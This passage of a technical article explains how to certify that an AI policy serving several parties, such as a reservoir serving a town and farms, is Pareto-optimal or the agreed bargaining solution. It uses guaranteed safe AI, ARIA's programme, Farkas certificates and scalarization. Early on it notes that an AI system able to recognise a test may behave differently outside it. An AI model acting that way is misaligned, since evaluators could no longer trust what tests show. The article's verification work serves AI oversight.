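# Certifying that a selected AI policy is Pareto-optimal or the agreed bargaining solution

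## What would it mean to certify a compromise policy?

Some AI systems act for several people or groups at once. An AI that controls the releases from a reservoir may serve both a town that drinks the water and farms that irrigate with it. In a dry year, more water for one means less for the other. Each person or group is a *party*, and the system's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does in each situation, possibly by choosing at random. A compromise policy trades off the parties' interests instead of pursuing only one party's.

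Certifying a policy means publishing it with extra data, called the *certificate*, that a simple program, called the *checker*, can use to confirm a claim about the policy. A modest claim is that the policy keeps every party above some minimum. Another is that the policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be at least as good for every party and better for at least one. A third is that the policy is exactly the compromise given by a formula the parties agreed on beforehand. Proving the modest claim establishes neither of the others, and the best-known research agenda for provable safety in AI concentrates on the modest claim.

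### World model, specification, verifier

That agenda is called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name for a family of approaches that had developed separately. The paper's criticism of testing is that red teams, people who try to make a system misbehave, can find failures, but finding none doesn't show how likely a failure still is, and that a system that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it. The paper instead proposes a quantitative guarantee, of the kind that regulators expect for aircraft and nuclear plants, built from three components.

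The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions change the world. For the reservoir, it would describe how releases and rain change the water level, and how each level affects tap water and crops. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. It might require that the chance of the town running out of water in a given year stay below one in a thousand. The *verifier* produces evidence, ideally a proof that outsiders can audit, that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

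Each component comes in grades. World models range from learned simulators that nobody can inspect to models formally verified against the laws of physics. Specifications range from the gut feelings of a pool of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, and Dalrymple and colleagues count only the top three levels as strong. At level 9 the verifier proves an upper bound on the probability of failure within the world model, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for a person to read. The world model can list a set of things that a person might do without assigning them exact probabilities, and the verifier then has to check the specification against every one of them.

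The paper's appendix formally defines a specification as a function that takes one policy and one world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permitted range.

A specification scores one policy at a time, but the definition allows that score to depend on how the policy compares with all the others. A mathematician could write "no other policy is better for everyone" as a function that returns 1 or 0. Most of the paper's examples don't involve such comparisons, such as a car staying within its rulebook or a DNA synthesiser rejecting sequences that could help to make a pathogen. The closest example is a data centre with many tenants, where Dalrymple and colleagues include efficient allocation according to business agreements in the specification, alongside legal compliance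 and security. They don't explain how a verifier would establish that an allocation is efficient. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, because fully meeting a target relieves the pressure to keep optimising. "As good as possible" is not obviously such a target, which is one reason people disagree over whether safety guarantees should cover efficiency at all.

They write that the criteria in the specification should ideally come from collective deliberation. They also expect certificates to help parties who distrust one another, since all of them can audit the specification and the proof. They compare this to nuclear treaties, which states ratified partly because each could verify what the others were doing.

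### The bargaining solver and ARIA's programme

Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, sketched an earlier plan in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), in which a chain of separate components would together produce a safe and very capable system. AI services would help the human stakeholders write down what they want in the language of a shared world model. A learning algorithm would then find policies that do well under various weightings of those wants. Next, a "bargaining solver" would calculate what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and select a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution, using publicly verifiable randomness for any random choice. Finally, the stakeholders would read reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it, then decide by something like a weighted majority vote whether to deploy it.

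Formal verification in this plan covers the policies but not the choice among them. A verified simulator would search for ways a policy could go wrong, and a verified model checker would bound its performance. The plan describes the bargaining solver in one sentence. If the solver returned a policy that was safe but wasteful, or efficient but biased towards one stakeholder, the stakeholders would have to notice this from the reports.

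Davidad has since marked the post as largely outdated and pointed readers to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the programme's thesis that an AI "gatekeeper" would let another AI system operate only within agreed limits, based on proof certificates that a verified checker had accepted. A typical certificate would concern one system and establish that, if it starts in condition A, the probability that it is later in condition B lies within a stated range.

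The thesis covered bargaining elsewhere, in TA1.4 (technical area 1.4, on "sociotechnical integration"). Researchers in that area were to help groups of stakeholders deliberate about acceptable risks, and to "suggest quantitative bargaining solutions that could facilitate multi-objective certifiable ML". Multi-objective certifiable ML presumably means machine learning that still yields provable systems when there are several objectives.

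ARIA followed in October 2024 with a call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offering £3.4 million for two to six teams. One open problem it listed was which bargaining solutions could best handle "irreconcilable differences" in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances and preferences. ARIA suggested approaches such as combining several specifications into one score, and exploring the trade-offs by trial and error until the search reaches a policy that implements the bargaining solution. It did not list the related problem of how an outsider would confirm that the search had found such a policy.

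The agency later funded six teams, which are listed on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The team led by Markus Brill is closest to the bargaining question because it works on aggregating safety preferences. The other five work on law-following AI, formal models of society, the governance of AI research organisations, privacy-preserving verification and public deliberation about specifications.

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, a September 2026 paper from that project, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues ask which options a society should consent to when each voter reports how much she values every option and which of them she accepts. They give three grounds for ruling an option out: too few voters accept it, it disproportionately burdens a minority, or a decisively better option exists. This leaves a set of options, and the choice among them is "decided downstream". The approach is closer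 to setting the parties' limits than to computing a compromise.

Their experiments show that a test of acceptability can pass options that some voters reject, even when everyone approves another. In 175 of 319 elections from CoVal, a dataset on values in AI answers, at least one option had every voter's approval. Four of the rules they tested don't require preferring such options. In 132 to 154 of those elections, depending on the rule, these four passed options that some voters rejected.

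Meanwhile, the programme around this work changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had stopped the programme's machine-learning part shortly before applications closed because frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that the capabilities a dedicated team was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive anyway. Nora Ammann then took over as programme director. The second version of the thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moved the £18 million for machine learning into tools for formal modelling and proof and made cybersecurity the first field of application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million, and the agency has dropped a planned second call for "cyber-physical" applications, in which software steers physical processes such as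 a power grid.

After the refocusing, Ammann still names quantitative bargaining solutions among the concerns of TA1.4, now including cases where information about people's preferences is partial. But the change probably delays a demonstration of them, because a grid operator has to favour some users when power runs short, while a cryptographic library is correct or incorrect for all its users alike. Ammann does keep grids, supply chains and similar systems as later targets.

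*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same separation as ARIA. It puts the balancing of competing preferences under specifying what a system should do, and methods for systems "guaranteed to meet their specifications" under building it. A certified compromise needs both kinds of work.

### A reservoir for Town and Farms

An example with two parties, Town and Farms, and two days is enough to define the terms exactly. On day one, the AI that runs the reservoir has three options. It can release the water to Town, which is worth 12 to Town and nothing to Farms, or release it to Farms, which is worth 10 to Farms and nothing to Town. Either release empties the reservoir and leaves no decision for day two. The third option is to share the water, which gives each party 2 and leaves enough for a second day. On day two, the AI can repair the channel,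 which is worth 6 to Town and 4 to Farms, or coast, which is worth 3 to each.

This is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard world model for decisions over time. An MDP consists of states (here "day one" and "day two with water left"), the actions available in each state, the probabilities with which one state follows another, and rewards. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. An ordinary MDP gives one reward at each step, but this one gives a pair, one number for each party. The reservoir's transitions are all certain, which keeps the arithmetic easy, but the definitions would be the same with random rainfall.

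A party's *payoff* from a policy is its expected utility in the world model: add up the party's rewards along each possible course of events, then average over the courses by their probabilities. The rewards are utilities, so they already stand for how much each party cares about the water, and not for cubic metres. The parties have also agreed on a *per-party constraint*, a floor of 4 under each payoff. Four plans involve no randomness:

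| Plan | Town | Farms | Meets both floors of 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to Town | 12 | 0 | No |
| Release to Farms | 0 | 10 | No |
| Share, then repair | 8 | 6 | Yes |
| Share, then coast | 5 | 5 | Yes |

The AI may also choose among the plans at random. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) makes the same assumption for an agent with two principals, which picks one policy at random at the start, with fixed probabilities, and follows it to the end. Each party's expected payoff is then the average of its payoffs under the policies, weighted by those probabilities. A fair coin toss between the two releases gives Town an expected payoff of 6 and Farms 5, which meets both floors, even though one of them is certain to get nothing. A floor on expected payoff does not prevent this, so parties who want protection from a bad draw need a different constraint, such as a ceiling on the probability of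 getting nothing.

The *achievable set* contains every combination of payoffs that some policy can deliver, lotteries included. It has a simple shape because payoffs are linear in a policy's *occupancy measure*, which records how much the policy uses each action in each state. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) uses this measure for several parties with different rewards in one MDP. For example, a policy that releases to Town with probability 0.2 and otherwise shares, and that repairs with probability 0.75 if it reaches day two, has occupancies of 0.2 for releasing, 0.8 for sharing, 0.6 for repairing and 0.2 for coasting. Multiplying each occupancy by its pair of rewards and adding the results gives payoffs of (8.2, 4.6). The policy can also be recovered from its occupancies, since 0.6 divided by 0.6 + 0.2 is the 0.75 chance of repairing. The possible occupancies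 form a polytope, a figure with flat sides and corners, so the achievable payoffs do too.

For the reservoir, with Town's payoff on the horizontal axis and Farms' payoff on the vertical axis, the achievable set is a four-sided figure with a corner for each plan. Its upper right-hand boundary, the *frontier*, runs straight from (0, 10) to (8, 6), then bends and runs straight to (12, 0). Farms gives up 1 for every 2 that Town gains before the bend, and 3 for every 2 after it. The remaining corner, Coasting at (5, 5), lies below and to the left of the frontier. The floors leave only the part of the frontier from (4, 8) through (8, 6) to about (9.3, 4).

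### Efficient, and agreed

A policy is *Pareto-optimal*, or efficient, if no other policy is at least as good for every party and better for at least one. It is *weakly Pareto-optimal* if no other policy is strictly better for every party, which is easier to satisfy. Suppose engineers found a way to release the water to Town that left 1 for Farms, for payoffs of (12, 1). The old release, at (12, 0), would no longer be Pareto-optimal, but it would still be weakly Pareto-optimal because no policy gives Town more than 12. In the reservoir as it stands, the same policies meet both definitions because no part of the frontier is exactly horizontal or vertical.

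Coasting fails both definitions, because sharing and then repairing is better by 3 for Town and by 1 for Farms. Even a fair coin toss between the two releases is better than coasting for Town and equally good for Farms. But coasting meets both floors, so one could still correctly prove that the policy respects every party's limit.

Efficiency is not fairness, either. Releasing all the water to Town is Pareto-optimal. To single out one point on the frontier the parties need a *bargaining rule*, a formula that picks one outcome from the achievable set and the disagreement point. The *disagreement point* gives the payoffs that the parties get if they reach no agreement. Here it is (0, 0), say because the gates stay shut until they settle. It does a different job from the floors: the disagreement point is the baseline for measuring what each party gains by agreeing, while the floor of 4 is a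 promise inside the agreement. Four rules come up again and again:

- **Nash:** pick the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point.
- **Kalai–Smorodinsky:** give every party the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for, and make that fraction as large as possible.
- **Egalitarian:** give every party the same gain, and make it as large as possible.
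- **Utilitarian:** pick the outcome with the largest sum of payoffs.

Even on this small frontier, the rules don't all select the same policy. The Nash and utilitarian rules both select sharing and repairing, at (8, 6), while the other two select lotteries that are somewhat better for Farms.

A policy can be efficient and satisfy every limit without being the one the parties agreed on. For example, a lottery that shares and repairs three times out of four and otherwise releases everything to Town has payoffs (9, 4.5). Both floors hold and the point lies on the frontier, but none of the four rules picks it. The *selector*, whoever runs the computation and chooses among the policies that pass, could give Farms this policy with valid proofs that it meets the floors and is efficient. If the parties had agreed on the Nash rule, Farms would get 1.5 less than it was due.

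The contents of a certificate depend on which of these claims it supports. Dalrymple takes the idea of a certificate from certifying algorithms, programs that output enough data with each answer for a much simpler program to check it. In an example this small, certifying the floors takes very little data, because the checker can recompute two payoffs and compare each with 4. To certify efficiency or a bargaining rule, the data must rule out every policy that the selector did not choose, including all the lotteries.

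Careful limits don't by themselves rule out a plan when both parties prefer another. Suppose each party approves of any plan that clears its floor, and the rule in use is the disapproval veto core, which Dong and colleagues designed to protect minorities. Under this rule, a coalition can block an option only if every member disapproves of it. Town and Farms both approve of coasting, so they can't block it, alone or together, even though both would rather have the channel repaired.

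## How does proving each party's constraint differ from proving efficiency?

Adding up each party's rewards proves that coasting meets both floors, since 2 + 3 is more than 4. The proof doesn't depend on the repair option, so it would still be correct if repairing the channel were worth a million to each party.

Nobody can prove that coasting is efficient, because sharing and repairing gives (8, 6), which is better for both Town and Farms. Even for an efficient policy, a proof of efficiency has a different form from a proof that the policy meets the floors. To prove that a policy π meets the floors, we only need to show that it gives Town and Farms at least 4 each. To prove that π is efficient, we need to show that every policy π′ in the world model that is at least as good as π for both parties is exactly as good for both, which the payoffs of π alone can't establish.

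When someone adds an action to the world model, the old policies keep their payoffs, so every proof about the floors stays valid, but a proof of efficiency may fail. The efficiency proof for the release to Town, for example, would fail if engineers found a way to leave 1 for Farms. A selector could also make a wasteful policy provably efficient within the model by leaving out the better action.

Disproving efficiency is simple. *Fair and Efficient Allocations* (Bu and Tao, 2026) points out that, in the division of goods, a better allocation is a certificate of inefficiency. A proof of efficiency can't check the alternatives one by one, because with lotteries there are infinitely many.

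### Farkas' lemma

Farkas' lemma, a basic result of linear programming, avoids this problem. Any solution to a list of linear inequalities proves that the list can be solved. When there is no solution, the lemma guarantees a proof of that too. One can multiply the inequalities by suitable nonnegative numbers and add them to get a contradiction.

Suppose Town asks whether any policy would give it 9 without pushing Farms below 6. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the probabilities of releasing to Town, releasing to Farms, sharing then repairing, and sharing then coasting. Town is asking for a solution to this list, with none of the four numbers negative:

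- 12*a* + 8*c* + 5*d* ≥ 9 (Town's payoff)
- 10*b* + 6*c* + 5*d* ≥ 6 (Farms' payoff)
- *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* = 1

Adding the two payoff lines gives 12*a* + 10*b* + 14*c* + 10*d* ≥ 15. Multiplying the last line by 14 gives 14*a* + 14*b* + 14*c* + 14*d* = 14. Subtracting the second result from the first leaves −2*a* − 4*b* − 4*d* ≥ 1, which is impossible because the left side can't be positive. So no policy does what Town wants. A checker needs only the multipliers 1, 1 and 14, however they were found.

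### Visit counts and party weights

Listing the plans works for the reservoir, but a model with only twenty yes-or-no decisions can have about a million deterministic plans. *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (Funke, Jantsch and Baier, 2019) applies the lemma to the states and actions of an MDP rather than to its plans, for a single goal. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) extends this to several objectives at once, such as reaching a goal with probability at least 0.9 while hitting an error with probability at most 0.2. Part of the motivation is that the programs that verify probabilistic models have had bugs.

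To certify that *some* policy meets all the thresholds, one publishes its expected visit counts, or occupancies, which describe how much the policy uses each action. For coasting, these are 1 for sharing, 1 for coasting and 0 for the other three actions. The checker confirms that the policy doesn't leave any state more often than it enters it, counting the start as an entry, and that the sum of the counts times the rewards reaches each threshold. One could publish the policy itself, but the checker would then have to work out its probabilities, while checking the counts takes only multiplication and addition.

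A certificate that *no* policy meets all the thresholds consists of a weight for each party and, for each state, an upper bound on the weighted total that the parties can still get from there. When Town requests (9, 6), the weights are 1 and 1, and the bounds are 14 for day one and 10 for day two. The checker confirms one Bellman inequality for each of the five actions, and then that 14 is less than 9 + 6. Baier and colleagues' certificates cover probabilities of reaching a goal and long-run averages, but the same kind of inequality works for the reservoir's rewards.

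They tested a prototype on an ordinary desktop computer, using models of network protocols and similar systems with 184 to 14,727 states and two to five objectives. Solving for a certificate took less than two seconds on average for every model and type of claim. Building the linear program took longer, up to 72 seconds. Their algorithm looks for a certificate of the claim and, if there is none, for a certificate of its negation, so it solves at most two linear programs where an ordinary verifier solves one. Storm, an established tool that produces no certificates, answered most of the same questions in under 0.1 seconds.

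Baier and colleagues also looked for the smallest part of each model that is enough to prove a claim when everything outside it counts as the worst outcome. In a protocol with 4,864 states in which several clients share a server, under 1% of the states were enough to prove that some policy meets all the thresholds, because a proof about one policy can ignore the states that the policy never visits. For a proof that every policy meets at least one of the thresholds, the smallest part they found had 89% of the states. But in a model of the FireWire network protocol, some claims about every policy needed only about 2% of the states.

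A follow-up paper, *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025), covers ω-regular properties, which are conditions on how a system behaves forever, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". Its certificate first identifies the groups of states where a policy can stay forever and the combinations of properties it can satisfy there. Treating each group as a single state then leaves a problem that the earlier certificates can handle.

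On 167 models, certifying the division into groups added less than 25% to the running time in about 88% of cases. On 165 questions about several properties, certification often no more than doubled the running time, though a few took far longer. The tool used exact fractions, which prevented rounding errors.

The certificates grow linearly with the model but exponentially with the number of properties, because they cover combinations of properties. This exponential growth is probably unavoidable in general. Baier and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a policy can satisfy all the properties together by staying in one group. This means the question is in NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short, easily checked proofs, and is at least as hard as every other question in NP. A "yes" therefore has a short proof, but a "no" generally doesn't unless NP equals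 coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have such proofs. Most researchers doubt that the two classes are equal.

### Thresholds just above the selected payoffs

A selector who has picked (8, 6) could try to prove it efficient by setting thresholds of 8.1 and 6.1 and publishing a certificate that no policy meets both. Weights of 1 and 1 are enough, since no policy's weighted total exceeds 14 and the thresholds add up to 14.2. The same method correctly fails for coasting, because (8, 6) meets thresholds of 5.1 and 5.1.

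This is nearly a proof of Pareto optimality, but it lets two kinds of waste through. For example, a policy that always shares and then coasts one time in fifty has payoffs of (7.94, 5.98). It passes because no policy is better by 0.1 for both parties, although always repairing is better for both. One version of the certificates of Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz avoids this flaw by ruling out policies that strictly exceed every threshold. The selector can then set the thresholds at exactly the payoffs of the chosen policy, so the wasteful policy fails and (8, 6) still passes.

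But that version proves only *weak* Pareto optimality. In the reservoir where a release to Town can leave 1 for Farms, the old release at (12, 0) would still pass with a weight of 1 for Town and 0 for Farms.

An exact test of Pareto-optimality requires some payoffs to strictly exceed their thresholds and others only to reach them. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) call queries of this kind extended achievability queries in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. For each party in turn, the test checks whether some policy gives that party strictly more and nobody less. If no such policy exists for any party, the selected policy is Pareto-optimal. In the modified reservoir, the policy worth (12, 1) gives Farms more and nobody less, so the selected policy fails the test. A certificate that gives every party a positive weight, with an upper bound on the weighted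 sum that the selected policy exactly reaches, would settle all these queries at once.

### Easy with lotteries, hard without

If the world model is a finite MDP, the payoffs are expected sums of rewards and the parties accept lotteries, a policy is easy to test for efficiency. The test takes one linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear inequalities and can be solved in time polynomial in its size. *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (Perny, Weng and colleagues, 2013) gives a program of this kind for the case where later rewards count for less, with visit frequencies as the variables. The test maximises the parties' total gain over the policy being tested, while requiring that no party gets less than it does under that policy. The maximum gain is 4 for coasting (3 for Town and 1 for Farms) and 0 for sharing and repairing.

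The test doesn't require computing the whole frontier, which can be very large. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that deterministic policies can reach every corner of the achievable set. But Etessami and colleagues constructed models with only two objectives in which the number of corners on the frontier grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states.

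*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that when the parties share one set of transition probabilities, randomised policies that depend only on the current state can reach every point of the frontier. If Town and Farms had different models of the rain, some points might require a policy that depends on the whole history, and a related optimisation problem is NP-hard.

Some parties will refuse randomised policies. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) points out that doctors often dislike leaving a treatment to chance. Random behaviour is also harder to debug. The paper proves that deciding whether there is a policy with neither randomness nor memory that meets given thresholds is NP-complete, even with two objectives.

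The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers on a list add up exactly to a target. One of many states is reached at random, each with a probability proportional to a number on the list, and in each state the policy must serve one objective or the other. The policy meets both thresholds only if the numbers for the states where it serves the first objective add up to the target. Randomizing would make this trivial, since the policy could serve the first objective with the right probability in every state.

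Proving efficiency is no easier without lotteries. Perny and colleagues cite the result that deciding whether some deterministic policy dominates a given set of payoffs is NP-hard, so confirming that none does is coNP-hard. Weights may also fail to prove efficiency. Suppose the channel is beyond repair and the parties have ruled out lotteries, which leaves only the payoffs (12, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5). Coasting, which gives (5, 5), is then efficient because each release leaves one party with nothing. But no weights can prove it, because for coasting to have the highest weighted total, Farms' weight would have to be at least 1.4 times Town's and Town's at least as large as Farms', and both can't hold.

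Indivisible goods raise the same difficulty. If each person's value for a bundle is the sum of her values for the items, it is easy to check that an allocation has the largest total value, because each item must go to someone who values it most. But checking that an allocation is Pareto-optimal is coNP-complete even for two people, according to Bu and Tao. *Efficient Reallocation under Additive and Responsive Preferences* (2016) adds that the hardness for two people is "weak", meaning that it depends on very large numbers in the valuations. With an unlimited number of people, the problem is hard even when the numbers are small and each person starts with only two objects. So, unless NP equals coNP, some efficient allocations have no short certificate of efficiency.

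These are worst cases, and problems in practice can be easier. Delgrange and colleagues approximated the frontier for models with tens of thousands of states, where the number of deterministic memoryless policies often exceeded 10 to the power of 10,000. Their method produced no certificates, but certificates are possible for another kind of discrete problem. In *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability*, Jabs, Berg and colleagues (2025) made a solver for yes-or-no decisions with several objectives log its reasoning in a form that a separate program can check.

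Whenever the solver finds a solution, it adds a rule that excludes every solution that is no better on any objective than the one it found, and it continues until the rules contradict each other. The contradiction proves that the log contains a solution for every efficient outcome. Writing the log added 14% to 29% to the running time on average, depending on the solving method. The log can grow with the search, whereas the reservoir's certificate has only two weights and two state values.

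## How can weights prove that no policy is better for everyone?

Weights of 1 for Town and 1 for Farms are enough to prove that sharing the water and then repairing the channel is efficient. The proof takes three lines and works for any number of parties:

1. Let π be a policy with the largest weighted total of payoffs, where every party's weight is positive.
2. Suppose another policy π′ were at least as good for every party and better for one. Then no term of its weighted total would be smaller than the same term for π, and at least one would be larger.
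3. So π′ would have a larger weighted total than π, which contradicts line 1.

*The Refutation Gap* (2026) points out that a claim of optimality has two parts, each needing its own evidence. Here, the first is that the selected policy has a weighted total of 14, which takes one addition to check. The second is that no policy has a higher total. The four plans have totals of 12, 10, 14 and 10, and a lottery over them can't exceed 14 because its total is an average of theirs. This argument doesn't depend on how the world model works or on whether the parties accept lotteries.

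Many other weights would also work, because sharing and repairing has the largest total whenever Town's weight is between 0.5 and 1.5 times Farms'. The lottery worth (9, 4.5) shares and repairs three times out of four and otherwise releases everything to Town. Only weights in the ratio 3 to 2 work for it, because both of its plans have to tie for the largest total. With weights of 3 for Town and 2 for Farms, both total 36. Bachtler (2026), in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, proves the general rule that the weights that work for a mixture are exactly those that work for every corner in it.

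### Zero weights prove less

If a party's weight is zero, line 2 of the proof fails, because that party can gain without changing the total. This is why weights of 1 and 0 let the old release (12, 0) pass in the modified reservoir, where (12, 1) is also possible. With any positive weight *w* for Farms, (12, 1) scores 12 + *w* and (12, 0) scores 12.

There is one exception. If only one combination of payoffs reaches the largest weighted total, it is efficient even when some weights are zero (Ehrgott 2007, *Mathematical Programming Techniques in Multiobjective Optimization*). In the original reservoir example, weights of 1 and 0 would prove the release to Town efficient, since no other policy is worth 12 to Town. But the checker would then also have to confirm that no other policy is worth 12 to Town. It is simpler to publish weights of 2 and 1, which give the release a total of 24 and the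 next-best policy, sharing and repairing, 22.

Positive weights also limit how much one party can gain from a different policy relative to what another party loses. Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, calls an efficient policy *properly efficient* if there is a number M such that, whenever another policy gives one party a gain, some other party loses at least 1/M of that gain. He proves that positive weights guarantee this, and that M need be no larger than the largest ratio between two weights multiplied by one less than the number of parties.

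For two parties with equal weights, M is 1, so neither Town nor Farms can gain more by leaving (8, 6) than the other loses. Weights of 1,000 and 1 would also prove efficiency, but they would allow a trade in which one party gives up 1 and the other gains 1,000.

### Benson's test

A selector can find the weights with the linear program from the previous section, which maximises the parties' total gain while requiring that no party gets less than under the tested policy. Benson introduced this test in 1978, and *Proper efficiency, scalarization and transformation in multi-objective optimization* (2019) states it for general problems.

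For coasting, the solver returns sharing and repairing. An improvement with the largest possible total gain is itself efficient, because anything better for one party and no worse for the others would have a larger total gain. *Efficient weight vectors from pairwise comparison matrices* (2016) uses the same kind of linear program on the importance scores that people derive by comparing criteria two at a time. The program either confirms that a set of scores is efficient or returns an efficient set that dominates it.

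When the test finds no improvement, the weights come from its *dual*, a second linear program that accompanies the first. Solving the dual gives each party a weight of at least 1, and these weights minimize the gap between the best weighted total of any policy and the tested policy's total. For the lottery worth (9, 4.5), weights of 1 and 1 leave a gap of 0.5, because the best total is 14 and the lottery's is 13.5. Weights of 1.5 and 1 leave no gap, because the lottery and the best plans all score 18. The extra 0.5 in Town's weight is the multiplier on the requirement that Town not lose.

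When the achievable set has flat sides, the smallest excess equals the largest gain by linear programming duality. An efficient policy has a largest gain of 0, so some weights leave no excess. These weights are positive because each is at least 1. Every efficient policy therefore has positive weights that prove it efficient, which is the converse of the three-line proof.

Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell established this geometrically in 1953. Isermann's *Proper Efficiency and the Linear Vector Maximum Problem* (1974) showed that every efficient solution of a linear problem is properly efficient. *A Multi-Objective Interpretation of Optimal Transport* (2017) states the theorem in a form that suits a checker, with a positive weight for each objective and a dual variable for each equality constraint. The reservoir problem has one equality constraint, that the four plans' probabilities add up to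 1, and its dual variable is 14.

The achievable set of a finite MDP always has flat sides, so if the parties accept lotteries and the selected policy is efficient, weights that certify it exist. A linear program will find them, so the selector should always provide this certificate.

### Curved frontiers

On a curved frontier, positive weights can fail to certify an efficient policy even when the achievable set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its points. Suppose the AI's only choice is to divert an amount *x* of Town's water, between 0 and 1, to Farms. Town gets 12 − *x*² and Farms gets *x*. Diverting nothing is efficient, because any diversion leaves Town worse off. But with equal weights the best *x* is 0.5, and lowering Farms' weight to a hundredth of Town's only reduces it to 0.005. No positive weight for Farms brings it to 0. Benson's test correctly finds no improvement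 on (12, 0), but its dual can only bring the bound on the excess as close to 0 as one likes, without reaching it.

The policy isn't properly efficient. At *x* = 0.01, Farms gains 100 times what Town loses, and the ratio grows as the diversion shrinks. Geoffrion regarded such policies as anomalies that a decision-maker would hardly want. He proved that, when the payoffs are concave functions on a convex set, the policies that positive weights can select are exactly the properly efficient ones. He also concluded from the work of Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell that, if the payoffs are continuous and the set is closed, every other efficient outcome is a limit of properly efficient ones.

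So a selector who wants (12, 0) could instead divert 0.005 and certify that policy. Or the selector could prove (12, 0) efficient by showing first that no policy gives Town more than 12, and then that no policy that gives Town 12 also gives Farms more than 0.

### Chebyshev scalarization

*Chebyshev scalarization* replaces the weighted total with the largest weighted shortfall from a reference point, and selects the policy that makes this shortfall smallest. The reference point is usually the most that each party could get if the policy served it alone. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for learning policies with several objectives, credits the method to Steuer and Choo (1983).

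In the reservoir example, the reference is (12, 10). With equal weights, sharing and repairing has a largest shortfall of 4, which is the same for both parties. The largest shortfall is 7 for coasting, 10 for the release to Town and 12 for the release to Farms.

Weighting each party by one half proves that no lottery can bring the larger shortfall below 4. With these weights, the reference scores 11 and no policy scores above 7, so under any lottery the two shortfalls average at least 4, and the larger one is at least as big as the average.

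The computation produces the weights of one half. The largest of several shortfalls equals their largest weighted average over all weights that add up to 1, so minimising it means looking for a policy and weights at the same time. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) rewrites the problem this way for an agent that learns by trial and error. Its algorithm also has to learn the best policy for each party alone, because the reference point depends on those policies.

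The selected policy can depend heavily on the reference. If Farms' reference were 12 instead of 10, the selected policy would change from (8, 6) to a lottery worth about 6.7 to each party. In machine learning the reference is often a running estimate. *GraphAllocBench* uses one, and *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) rescales each objective by the lowest and highest returns seen so far in training. A checker, however, needs fixed values. If those values are supposed to be each party's best possible payoff, the certificate must also prove that they are.

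*Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the result that a policy is weakly Pareto-optimal if and only if it is the Chebyshev optimum for some weights. The result doesn't require convexity. In the reservoir example with a channel beyond repair and no lotteries, the payoffs are (12, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5), and no weighted total selects coasting, which gives (5, 5). Chebyshev scalarization with equal weights does select it, because its largest shortfall is 7, compared with 10 and 12 for the other two policies.

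The averaging proof no longer works there, though, because even the best weights prove only that every plan's largest shortfall is at least about 5.5, which is what a lottery between the two releases would achieve. To prove that 7 is the minimum, the checker has to go through the plans.

Chebyshev scalarization may also select a policy that is only weakly efficient, because it compares policies only by their largest shortfall. Suppose that, in the original reservoir example, the parties rule out lotteries and a better pump makes possible a plan worth (8, 8). Its shortfalls are 4 and 2, so its largest is 4, the same as for the plan worth (8, 6). The method may return either plan, although the new one is better for Farms and no worse for Town.

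The *augmented* form fixes this by adding a small multiple of the sum of the shortfalls. With a multiplier of 0.01, the old plan scores 4.08 and the new one 4.06. If one policy is at least as good as another for everyone and better for at least one party, its maximum shortfall is no larger and its sum is smaller, so its score is lower. Any policy with the lowest score is therefore efficient.

Weights of one half still certify (8, 6) in the original reservoir, since shortfalls that average at least 4 also add up to at least 8. But the multiple has to be small, because with the channel beyond repair, a multiple above 1.5 would select the release to Town instead of coasting.

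Machine-learning researchers often use a *smooth* version, which replaces the maximum with a function that responds to every party's shortfall. *GraphAllocBench* found this version the most robust of the methods it tried on strongly non-convex frontiers. The smooth version's optimum can differ from the original's, depending on a smoothing parameter that moves the function between the pure maximum and something close to a weighted sum.

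### KKT conditions and neural policies

The *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions* extend the idea of weights to smooth problems that aren't linear. Let *x* be the numbers that describe the policy, let u_i(*x*) be party *i*'s payoff, and let the constraints be g_j(*x*) ≥ 0. The conditions ask for weights λ_i and multipliers y_j ≥ 0 such that:

- *x* meets every constraint.
- y_j · g_j(*x*) = 0 for every *j*, so that only a constraint with no slack can have a positive multiplier.
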